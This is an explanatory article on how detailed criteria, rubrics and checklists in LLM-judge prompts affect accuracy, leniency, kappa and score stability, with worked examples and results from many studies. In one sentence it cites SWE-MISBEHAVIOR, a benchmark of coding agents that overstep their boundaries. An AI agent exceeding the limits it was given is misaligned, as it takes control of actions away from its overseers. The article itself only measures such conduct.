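# Step-by-step criteria versus free-form judgement in prompts for LLM judges

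## What a criteria prompt asks of an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that someone has prompted to assess an output, usually a text that another model wrote. It reads the material together with some instructions and returns a verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

$$E \leftarrow P_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material to assess, $C$ is the context around it (mostly the prompt template), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $E$ is the evaluation that the model $P_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ generates. Once a developer has picked the model and collected the answers, only $C$ is left to choose.

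LLM judges became popular because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics are crude. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, so they give low scores to good answers that use different words. An LLM judge is cheap per verdict, and a developer can adapt it to a new task by rewriting the prompt. Researchers use judges to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews their use in medicine, and some training methods use a judge's scores as rewards for another model. However, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

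Most judges either mark an answer correct or incorrect, as with a maths problem, give it a score, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie. Comparing many systems in pairs takes many judgements, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring requires fewer judgements, but scores are likely to drift more than pairwise choices when the developer changes the judge model. For any of the three tasks, the prompt may also include a trusted reference answer for comparison.

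### The three parts of a judge prompt

A free-form prompt states the task and leaves the rest to the model. A longer prompt can also specify what the judge must check, in what order, and what it must write down. A developer can specify any one of these without the others.

For example, a problem might ask for the final price of an $80 item after a shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%. A candidate answer correctly calculates that the price rises by $20 to $100, then takes "20% off" to mean $20 off and gets $80. The final figure is right, but the rule behind the last step is wrong, because 20% of a price is $20 only when the price is $100. If the price had risen by 50% to $120, the same rule would have given $100 instead of the correct $96.

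Here are two prompts for judging that answer.

| | Free-form prompt | Criteria prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether this answer is correct. | Decide whether this answer is correct. |
| What to check | (not stated) | The final price must be right. Every step must rest on a valid rule. One invalid step makes the whole answer incorrect. |
| In what order | (not stated) | Work out the price yourself. Compare it with the final price in the answer. Then go through the steps one at a time. |
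| What to write down | Reply "correct" or "incorrect". | Write one line on each step, then "correct" or "incorrect". |

A judge that follows the criteria prompt rejects the answer at the last step. Under the free-form prompt, the verdict depends on how the model interprets "correct". It will accept the answer if it checks only the final result and reject it if it checks each step, and both are reasonable readings of a one-line instruction. The right reading depends on the use, since someone who only needs the price has no reason to reject the answer, but a maths tutor does. The criteria therefore define what the verdict means, whether or not they also make the judge more careful.

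Vaugrante and Hagendorff's most detailed prompt for marking question-answer pairs has the same anatomy, with a heading for each part. A list of principles covers what to check: equivalent forms of an answer count as correct, every part of a multi-part question must be right, and one critical error fails the response even if its final answer looks plausible. A numbered list covers the order. The judge identifies the final claim, compares it with the reference answer, and only if the two match goes on to verify the reasoning. The output section then calls for a bare verdict with no explanation. So this prompt is strict about what to check and in what order, and it leaves no written checks for anyone to read afterwards. The $80 answer ought to fail at the step that verifies the reasoning. (The prompt also contains 14 worked examples, which are a further ingredient again.)

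### MT-Bench, G-Eval and the move to explicit criteria

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for most later judge prompts. In March, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, described a judge for summaries and dialogue that has all three parts. The developer writes a short task description and a definition of one quality, such as coherence, on a scale of 1 to 5. The model then writes its own list of evaluation steps from that definition. For coherence the steps were to read the article and find its main points, to check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and to assign a score. Finally the model receives everything together, along with the article and the summary, and fills in the score on a form. To get finer gradations than whole numbers, the method weights each possible score $s_i$ by the probability that the model gives it:

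$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

When GPT-4 judged summaries, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings across four qualities, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The best ROUGE variant reached 0.205.

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths, followed in June. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used it to compare GPT-4's choices between answers with those of 58 expert-level human raters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result did a lot to make LLM judges respectable. The paper's default prompt is near the free-form end of the range. It named six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but did not say what would satisfy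 any of them, and the judge gave one overall verdict.

MT-Bench now does little to separate strong judges from weak ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on it and on JudgeBench, a newer set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o and the much later GPT-5.4 scored almost the same, 0.451 and 0.457, on a scale of agreement beyond chance. On JudgeBench, they scored 0.309 and 0.606.

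After 2023 the field moved from single overall scores towards explicit criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, attribute the move partly to how little insight a single score gives into why an answer succeeded or failed. They sort judging schemes by how finely each divides the verdict. A holistic scheme gives one overall judgement, as MT-Bench does. An analytic scheme scores several qualities separately, as G-Eval does, and an atomic scheme reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question, as a checklist does. They also distinguish schemes that assess only the final output from schemes that assess the steps leading to it. Their reason for assessing steps is that a flawed argument can arrive at a correct answer, as in the price example.

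### Telling the parts apart

Much of the evidence for criteria prompts comes from comparisons that change several parts of the prompt at once. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a typical example. Its vague prompt only asks which of two responses is better. Its recommended prompt adds four criteria scored from 1 to 5, a brief justification for each score, a structured output format and the option of a tie. The advice may well be good, but if a judge did better with the second prompt, the comparison wouldn't show which addition was responsible.

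In an early test reported in the MT-Bench paper, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten maths questions, showed each pair of answers in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. This happened in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt, and in 6 of 20 when the prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself first. The drop has at least three possible causes: the judge solved the problem before judging, the prompt cut the six qualities down to correctness and helpfulness, and it added an instruction to identify and correct mistakes. A third version replaced solving first with a reference answer, which the judge had generated beforehand without seeing the candidates, and failures fell to 3 of 20. The comparison between the second and third versions is cleaner because the stated qualities stayed the same, but a difference of three cases in twenty is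 weak evidence.

One of GPT-4's errors from that study shows that a judge can also go wrong when it writes out its work. The problem was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. One candidate answer was $295. GPT-4 correctly wrote the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the candidate answer correct. When GPT-4 was given the same problem to solve on its own, it answered $280.

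Strong recent models mostly no longer have this weakness. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o was prompted to write its own answer first and then picked the correct answer 56.57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Norman and colleagues used a different prompt and measured 66.7% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A few studies have varied the parts separately. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, did this for G-Eval with ChatGPT as the judge. Adding the model-written steps raised the correlation with human ratings for the coherence of summaries from 0.344 to 0.450, but lowered it for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On a dialogue dataset, the steps made almost no difference to three qualities and lowered the correlation for the fourth. Changing what the judge wrote had a larger and more consistent effect. With no steps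 in the prompt, a written analysis before the rating raised the correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.635. Even an explanation written *after* the rating, when the number was already fixed, raised it to 0.557. Chiang and Lee guess that a model asked to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easier to justify.

The steps may have had little effect because they added little to the criteria. Chiang and Lee observe that the steps often paraphrase the criteria, and *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) reports the same average correlation, 0.523, with and without them once the criteria were informative. In G-Eval's test, removing the steps lowered the correlation by only 0.014. These findings don't count against staged checks in general, because a step such as "solve the problem before reading the answer" adds a new instruction instead of restating a definition.

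Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed one component at a time from a prompt that included criteria, a reference answer and written reasoning. The table shows GPT-4o's correlation with human scores.

| Prompt contents | With written reasoning | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.664 |
| Reference answer, no criteria | 0.591 | 0.570 |
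| Criteria, no reference answer | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 |

Written reasoning added almost nothing when the prompt included the criteria, but it added 0.065 when both the criteria and the reference answer were missing. Because the parts interact, a finding that explanations help, or that they are useless, applies to prompts like those in the experiment and may reverse when another part changes. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer work has not fully repeated this separation of the parts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models (models that produce their own reasoning before they answer) at three levels of prompt detail, but their most detailed level adds principles, steps and extra examples all at once.

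### Counting a judge's mistakes

The basic measures for a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect come from counting the right and wrong answers it accepts and rejects. This requires trusted labels for which answers are correct. A **false acceptance** is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a **false rejection** is a right answer that it rejects. **Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the labels. **Leniency**, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff define it, is the share of the judge's errors that are false acceptances.

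Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong (the counts are invented).

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Right answers rejected (false rejections) | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Leniency | 75% | 25% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.57 |

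Judges A and B each make 16 errors, so they have the same accuracy, but Judge A accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers and Judge B accepts only 4. Judge B is therefore the better choice for filtering out wrong answers.

Leniency depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge. Judge A accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. At the same rates, on a batch of 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, it would make 48 false acceptances and 1 false rejection. Its leniency would rise to 98% and its accuracy would fall to 51%, although its behaviour had not changed. Leniency also depends on what the labels record. If they record only whether the final answer is right, a judge that rejects the $80 answer for its bad step makes a false rejection. If they also cover the reasoning, accepting that answer is a false acceptance.

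**Cohen's kappa** corrects accuracy for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. Judge A accepts 88 of the 100 answers and the labels mark 80 as right, so $p_e = 0.88 \times 0.80 + 0.12 \times 0.20 = 0.728$ and $\kappa = (0.84 - 0.728)/(1 - 0.728) = 0.41$. A judge that accepted every answer in this batch would have 80% accuracy but a kappa of 0.

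Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* mentions a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and Norman and colleagues recommend treating kappa as the main figure. But kappa has a weakness when one label is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, one judge reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one type of violation and about zero on two others, where violations hardly ever occurred. Suppose 2 of 100 actions are violations and the judge flags 2 different ones. It agrees with the labels 96% of the time, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. The low figure is fair because the judge missed every violation, but it depends on only four actions, and changing one or two verdicts would change it a lot. For this reason, any kappa should appear with the four counts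 it is calculated from.

A criteria prompt also lets researchers compute kappa for each criterion, which can reveal differences that an overall figure would hide. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) did this for judges that applied seven criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, to chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Across three judge models, agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall and from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria.

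## How much instruction to give the judge

Someone writing a judge prompt first has to decide how much instruction to include, from a single line to several pages. The usual additions serve different purposes.

| Addition | What the writer supplies | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | The task and the permitted verdicts | Only the form of the reply |
| Named criterion | A word such as "coherence" | Which quality to judge |
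| Guidelines | A definition, rules for borderline cases, a description of each score | Where one verdict ends and the next begins |
| Procedure | An ordered list of checks | What the judge looks at before deciding |
| Examples | Sample answers with their verdicts | How the rules apply to particular cases |

One sentence of guidelines, for example, is enough to settle whether the $80 answer passes.

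In the best recent evidence, lengthening the prompt changes how strict the judge is but hardly affects its accuracy.

### Ten reasoning models on 600 hard questions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions on many subjects. They excluded multiple-choice questions and any that needed an image. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the open-weight gpt-oss 120b, judged the answers. Each judge received the question, Gemini's answer and the reference answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". They tested each model with each of three prompts at two settings of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs.

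The base prompt had a minimal instruction. The short prompt added fuller instructions and four examples. The long prompt had principles, ordered steps and 14 examples.

Accuracy averaged 96.5% across the 60 designs, and the worst design reached 92.7%. The table breaks the errors down by prompt. Each row covers 12,000 verdicts, and the last two columns are calculated from the published error totals and leniency rates.

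| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The judges assessed the same 600 answers under all three prompts, so the fall from 81.3% to 52.4% reflects a change in their behaviour. Reasoning effort made almost no difference. The judges made 623 errors at the default setting and 644 at the low one, with leniency of 69.2% and 66.9% respectively.

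Suppose a judge makes 21 errors on the 600 answers with either prompt, which is an accuracy of 96.5%. At the base prompt's leniency, about 17 of the errors are false acceptances and 4 are false rejections. At the long prompt's leniency, about 11 are false acceptances and 10 are false rejections. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that the judge accepts about six fewer wrong answers with the long prompt and rejects about six more right ones.

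Whether that is a good trade depends on how the answers are used. It suits a developer collecting correct solutions to train another model, since a wrong solution contaminates the training data, while losing a right one only makes the collection slightly smaller. It also suits a pipeline in which a person rechecks everything the judge rejects. It is a bad trade when right answers are rare and valuable, as in a search for solutions to problems that a model almost never solves.

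Benchmark scoring is a less obvious case, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. With 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections, the judge overstates the tested model's score by 13 answers in 600, or about 2.2 percentage points. With the long prompt's 11 false acceptances and 10 false rejections, it overstates the score by one answer. A developer who wants an accurate overall score might prefer the long prompt, even though the judge makes 21 errors with either prompt.

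The illustration holds the number of errors fixed, but in the experiment it rose from 406 with the base prompt to 475 with the long one. The long prompt removed 81 false acceptances and added 150 false rejections, so it is better than the base prompt only if a false acceptance is nearly twice as bad as a false rejection. The short prompt looks like a much better trade-off, since it removed 47 false acceptances and added 27 false rejections.

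### Where the extra rejections came from

Two of the ten models account for the whole rise in total errors. The table gives false acceptances, then false rejections, for six of the judges. Each cell covers 1,200 verdicts.

| Judge | Base prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 and 4 | 22 and 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 and 9 | 22 and 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 and 7 | 18 and 18 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 and 9 | 4 and 25 |
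| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 and 12 | 30 and 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 and 2 | 61 and 2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra rejected more often, but their false acceptances did not fall. Across the other eight models, false acceptances fell from 289 to 205 and false rejections rose from 63 to 116, so total errors fell from 352 to 321. GPT-5.5 is closest to the worked example, since its total number of errors barely changed but the balance between false acceptances and false rejections changed a lot.

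The last two rows show why a developer should look at the counts as well as the leniency rate. Claude Sonnet 5 made fewer errors of both kinds under the long prompt, yet its leniency rose slightly, from 73.9% to 75.0%, making it the only model that did not become stricter by that measure. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 13 fewer wrong answers, but its leniency stayed near 97% because it hardly ever rejects a right answer under any prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may favour answers from a model of the same family. Changing the judge model moved leniency by up to 56.1 points, about twice the effect of the longest prompt, so developers can't rely on a few lines of instruction to make a lenient model strict.

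How the answers were labelled also matters for judging how bad the extra rejections are. Where at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth. That covers 553 of the 600 answers, 429 of them unanimous. On the unanimous answers every judge is right by definition, so a mistake that all 60 designs shared would not show up. They labelled only the remaining 47 answers by hand, and average accuracy on those was 64.4%. The headline figure of 96.5% therefore reflects how often these judges agree with one another more than how often they are right.

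Splitting the errors by type of label changes the picture.

| | Base | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *124 answers labelled by near-unanimous vote* | | | |
| False acceptances | 33 | 24 | 20 |
| False rejections | 14 | 33 | 139 |
| *47 answers labelled by hand* | | | |
| False acceptances | 297 | 259 | 229 |
| False rejections | 62 | 70 | 87 |

Of the 150 additional false rejections under the long prompt, 125 were of answers that the judges themselves had labelled by vote. On the hand-labelled answers, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.3% with the long prompt.

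Some of those 125 may be correct rejections, because the long prompt also fails an answer for a critical error in its reasoning. Suppose that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both report such an error under the long prompt, at both effort settings, and no other design does. The other 56 of the 60 designs (93%) accept the answer, so the vote marks it as correct and the four rejections count as mistakes, even if the error is real. It is equally possible that the two models reported flaws in sound reasoning. Until someone reads the answers, it is quite uncertain how much the long prompt reduces accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff say that the consensus labels weaken their findings on accuracy.

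The long prompt adds all its parts at once, so the experiment can't show which part made the judges stricter. The principles seem the most likely cause, since several of them give reasons to fail an answer.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using minimal prompt detail by default and checking the direction of errors. This advice makes sense for a developer who cares only about total accuracy. But their own counts suggest that at least the short prompt is better for a developer who mostly fears false acceptances.

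### Detail helps most where the task is vague

The same ten models also rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the scores with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. Prompt detail made almost no difference for sentiment, where agreement with the human ratings stayed between 0.963 and 0.964 (1 is perfect) under all three prompts. For toxicity, agreement rose from 0.910 to 0.941, and the average error per sentence fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale.

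People also agreed with one another less about toxicity than about sentiment, so there was more disagreement for a description of each score to resolve. Much of the gain came from one scale, which ran from −3 to 3. A judge can easily read 0 on that scale as "neutral" when it means halfway between harmless and very toxic. Without that scale, the average bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11 points.

An older paper, *Evaluating the Evaluator* by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, found a similar pattern across many more qualities. It compared four levels of instruction on eight datasets with 34 criteria. The first level used no prompt and took perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text, as the quality score. The second asked for a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The third added only the name of the criterion, and the fourth added a definition and a description of each score.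 For the "logicality" of a story, for example, a 1 meant the story was full of absurd things.

The table shows the correlation with human scores, averaged over criteria.

| Judge | Generic request | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

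On average, GPT-4 Turbo did better when the prompt named the criterion but barely improved when the definition was added, and Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone. Some datasets showed large gains, though. On creative stories with unusual criteria, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic request to 0.340 with the full rubric, and on step-by-step reasoning problems it rose from 0.294 to 0.392. On ordinary news summaries it rose only from 0.345 to 0.376, and perplexity did better than every prompt, at 0.408. Models can already judge fluent prose adequately, so defining it adds little.

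A rubric also can't give a judge an ability it lacks. When Murugadoss and colleagues tested judges on logical correctness, GPT-4 was the only one that gave low scores to bad solutions. Its correlation with human scores was 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B, which mostly rated illogical solutions as very good.

### Older judges and long guidelines

In 2024 there was good reason to keep prompts short, because weaker models coped badly with long ones. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had LLM judges mark short answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. Two prompts, of about 45 and 58 tokens, gave no guidelines. A third, of 245 tokens, gave rules for matching an answer to a reference, and a fourth, of 301 tokens, gave rules with examples. As the instructions got longer, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B agreed slightly more with people,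 while the other judges agreed less.

Thakur and colleagues suspect that the weaker judges couldn't follow many instructions at once, but contradictions in the prompts may also have contributed. The 245-token prompt includes an instruction to evaluate an answer as "True" or "False" and a later one to respond with "correct" or "incorrect". The 301-token prompt limits the judge to "correct" or "incorrect", but then includes an option, taken from the guidelines for human raters, to write "maybe correct" when in doubt. Longer prompts have more room for such contradictions, so a developer should check for them before blaming the model.

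Newer models seem to handle long prompts better. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, even Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, made 38 errors with the long prompt and 36 with the base prompt.

The trivia study also shows the effect of leaving the human raters' guidelines out of the judge's prompt. The raters had to mark under-specified answers wrong, so "December" fails if the reference answer is "December 20". The standard judge prompt did not include this rule. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the under-specified ones. Asked for the five Tudor monarchs, a model might list "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers, and a judge without the rule could reasonably accept that. Part of the judge's apparent leniency therefore came from the missing rule.

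To measure the lean towards acceptance, Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge applies the intended criteria with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability $P_+$. If $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $r$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, their equations reduce to

$$P_c = a + r - 1, \qquad P_+ = \frac{1 - r}{1 - P_c}$$

Judge A from the earlier invented example accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones, so $P_c = 0.35$ and $P_+ = 0.6/0.65 = 0.92$. Judge B accepts 85% and rejects 80%, which gives $P_c = 0.65$ and $P_+ = 0.57$. Unlike leniency, $P_+$ does not depend on how many answers are right. A value above 0.5 means the judge tends to accept when guessing. GPT-4 Turbo had 0.69, Llama 3 70B had 0.90 and Llama 2 70B had 0.99. Of the judges tested, only JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for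 judging, was below 0.5, with 0.19.

### A small test with a confusing result

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) tested different prompts with three judges, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, on 100 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. It compared the judges' majority verdicts with those of three human raters, who accepted 60% of the answers.

| Prompt | Answers accepted | Cohen's kappa with humans |
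|---|---|---|
| Main prompt: verdict and brief explanation | 58% | 0.79 |
| Open: verdict, no explanation requested | 68% | 0.66 |
| Detailed: main prompt plus a definition of truth | 61% | 0.73 |
| Closed: "only" True or False | 62% | 0.79 |

Compared with the main prompt, the detailed prompt's definition lowered kappa and made the judges no stricter. The detailed prompt looks stricter and more accurate than the open prompt, but that comparison is less fair because the open prompt, unlike the other two, doesn't ask for an explanation. One possible reason for the lower kappa is that the judges were told to count an answer as true if it describes the literal truth about the real world, whereas the human raters were told to check whether it agreed with the reference answer.

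None of these differences supports a strong conclusion. The open and closed prompts differ by little more than the word "only", yet kappa still moved from 0.66 to 0.79. With 100 answers, six or seven changed verdicts are enough to produce that gap. The judges were also much less consistent than current ones. Mistral 7B changed 18% of its verdicts under the open prompt, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten models changed 2.5% of theirs on average when only the level of detail differed.

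### Steadier scores across small changes of wording

A judge that gives a different score after someone fixes a typo in the prompt is hard to trust, even if its average accuracy is high. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) tests whether detailed instructions make scores less sensitive to such changes. Item response theory was developed in educational testing to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. The paper uses it to separate the quality of a text from the effects of the prompt.

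They scored the same texts under four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five words. The model then assumes that text $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, which is the same under every version $p$. If $q$ is the chance that the text scores $k$ or higher under version $p$, the logarithm of the odds is

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha_p\,(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})$$

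The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the score responds to quality. If a typo makes the judge harsher, the thresholds rise but the hidden qualities do not change.

Choi and colleagues derive two measures from this. The first is how much the spread in quality among texts with the same score changes between versions of the prompt. It is calculated as the standard deviation of that spread divided by its mean, $C_V = \sigma_V/\mu_V$, and they treat 0.1 or less as acceptable. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts rather than estimation error. They want this to be at least 0.7.

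On a dataset of dialogue replies with five criteria, detailed instructions mostly made the judges' scores vary less. Across six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, $C_V$ fell in 22 of 30 combinations of judge and criterion and rose in seven, and the average fell from about 0.23 to 0.16. Llama 4 Maverick's $C_V$ on naturalness fell from 0.49 to 0.19, and to 0.06 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But asking GPT-4o-mini for step-by-step reasoning raised its $C_V$ on all five criteria, from 0.21 to 0.47 on naturalness.

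Marginal reliability averaged about 0.71 with or without the detailed instructions. A finer scale improved it more. When the judges scored naturalness, coherence and engagingness from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 3, reliability reached 0.90 or higher for every judge, and a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. So fuller instructions are worth trying if scores change a lot after trivial edits, but changing the scale may help more if the judge can't tell good texts from mediocre ones. Neither measure compares the scores with human ratings, so a judge could do well on both and still be inaccurate.

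## Turning criteria into a yes-or-no checklist

Even with a description of each score, the judge must still decide how much each fault should count. A checklist replaces the scale with separate yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule can then turn the replies into a verdict. A checklist for the $80 answer might look like this.

| Question | Reply |
|---|---|
| Does the answer give $80 as the final price? | Yes |
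| Does it put the price after the rise at $100? | Yes |
| Does it treat the cut as a percentage of the new price, and not as a fixed sum? | No |
| Does it state the price in dollars? | Yes |

The answer passes three of the four checks. Depending on the rule for combining the checks, it could count as a good answer with one flaw or as a wrong answer.

### Splitting a quality into questions

In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe in detail the procedure for summaries and chatbot replies. People first choose the qualities to judge and break each one into parts. For example, they divide a summary's fluency into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They then write three to five seed questions for each quality.

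GPT-4o adds more specific versions of the seed questions and questions from other angles. From "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" it produces one question about incomplete sentences and another about the spelling of names. It then removes any question that repeats another, belongs to a different quality, or would not indicate a better text if answered yes. The finished lists have 20 to 35 questions per quality.

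The longer checklist helped only slightly. Without the extra questions, the average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.48 to 0.46 for summaries and from 0.55 to 0.53 for dialogue. Leaving out the removal step made almost no difference. A developer can therefore start with a few carefully written questions and add more when the judge misses something.

Some qualities are hard to judge with a yes or no. If the first half of a long report is clear and the second half is muddled, neither yes nor no is a good answer to "Is the report clear?" The developer can ask about each part separately or keep a graded scale for that quality.

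### Who writes the questions

A person or a model can write one checklist for a whole task. Lee and colleagues kept people in charge of the parts of each criterion and the seed questions because models working alone tended to mix up qualities such as coherence and fluency. But a checklist for a whole task can only contain general questions.

The alternative is to write a new checklist for each item. In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each user request and write 5 to 10 questions about it. Much smaller models then used those questions to judge every response to the request. When a request asks for the date 15 days after Christmas 2024, one question is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025". GPT-4o has already worked out the date, so the small judge only has to look for it.

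Wei and colleagues compared these lists with a fixed list of six questions about qualities such as relevance and depth, and with a judge that reasons freely before giving a score. The table shows how often five of their 13 small judges agreed with human choices on MT-Bench. Guessing would give 33.3% agreement, and people agreed with one another 64.7% of the time.

| Judge | Free reasoning, then a score | Fixed list | List for each item |
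|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.8% | 35.6% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

The checklists written for each item beat free reasoning for all 13 judges, though the gain was negligible for Llama 3.2 1B. The fixed checklist did worse than free reasoning for six of the 13, mostly the larger models. So the yes-or-no format can't be the main reason for the gains.

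A more likely reason is that the questions convey GPT-4o's understanding of the request. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues gave small judges GPT-4o's written analysis of a response in place of their own. Qwen2 7B then agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no part in the analysis, 60.3% of the time, up from 45.3%. Without a checklist, GPT-4o agreed with the human choices on MT-Bench 66.6% of the time, but Wei and colleagues report no agreement figures for large judges with one. Their results are a good reason to use a strong model to prepare work for a weak one, but little evidence on whether a strong judge needs a checklist.

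Questions that contain the solution can also cause scoring errors if that solution is wrong. If GPT-4o had calculated the date as January 8, every judge using the list would have marked down the correct responses. A developer who has reference answers should give them to the model that writes the questions and read a sample of the lists before using them.

### Combining the replies

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer passes check $i$ and 0 if it fails. A score over $n$ checks is then

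$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, $s$ is the share of yes replies, which is how CheckEval scores a text. The $80 answer gets 0.75. RocketEval replaces $a_i$ with the probability of a yes, relative to the combined probability of yes and no, so that a hesitant yes counts for less than a confident one.

When every question has equal weight, the criterion with the most questions still counts most towards the score. If eight of ten questions are about grammar, grammar determines 80% of the score, even if nobody intended that. Near-duplicate questions also give extra weight to whatever they ask about.

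Developers with labelled examples can fit the weights instead, but the gains so far are unreliable. Lee and colleagues fitted weights on a fifth of their summary data, and the correlation with human ratings rose for two of 12 judges and fell for the other ten. Wei and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each request. For one engineering problem with a seven-question checklist, the question about the radial stress in a cylinder got a weight of 0.296 and the one about its inner radius got 0.069, which seems sensible because the radius is much easier to get right. Across the 13 small judges, the fitted predictors improved agreement with individual human choices for only five. When they were used to rank whole chat models, the match with human votes improved or stayed the same for every judge.

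Under an all-must-pass rule, a single no rejects the answer. This suits tasks where any one fault is fatal, but the judge's mistakes add up. If each of $n$ independent checks wrongly fails a good answer with probability $q$, the chance of rejecting a good answer is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

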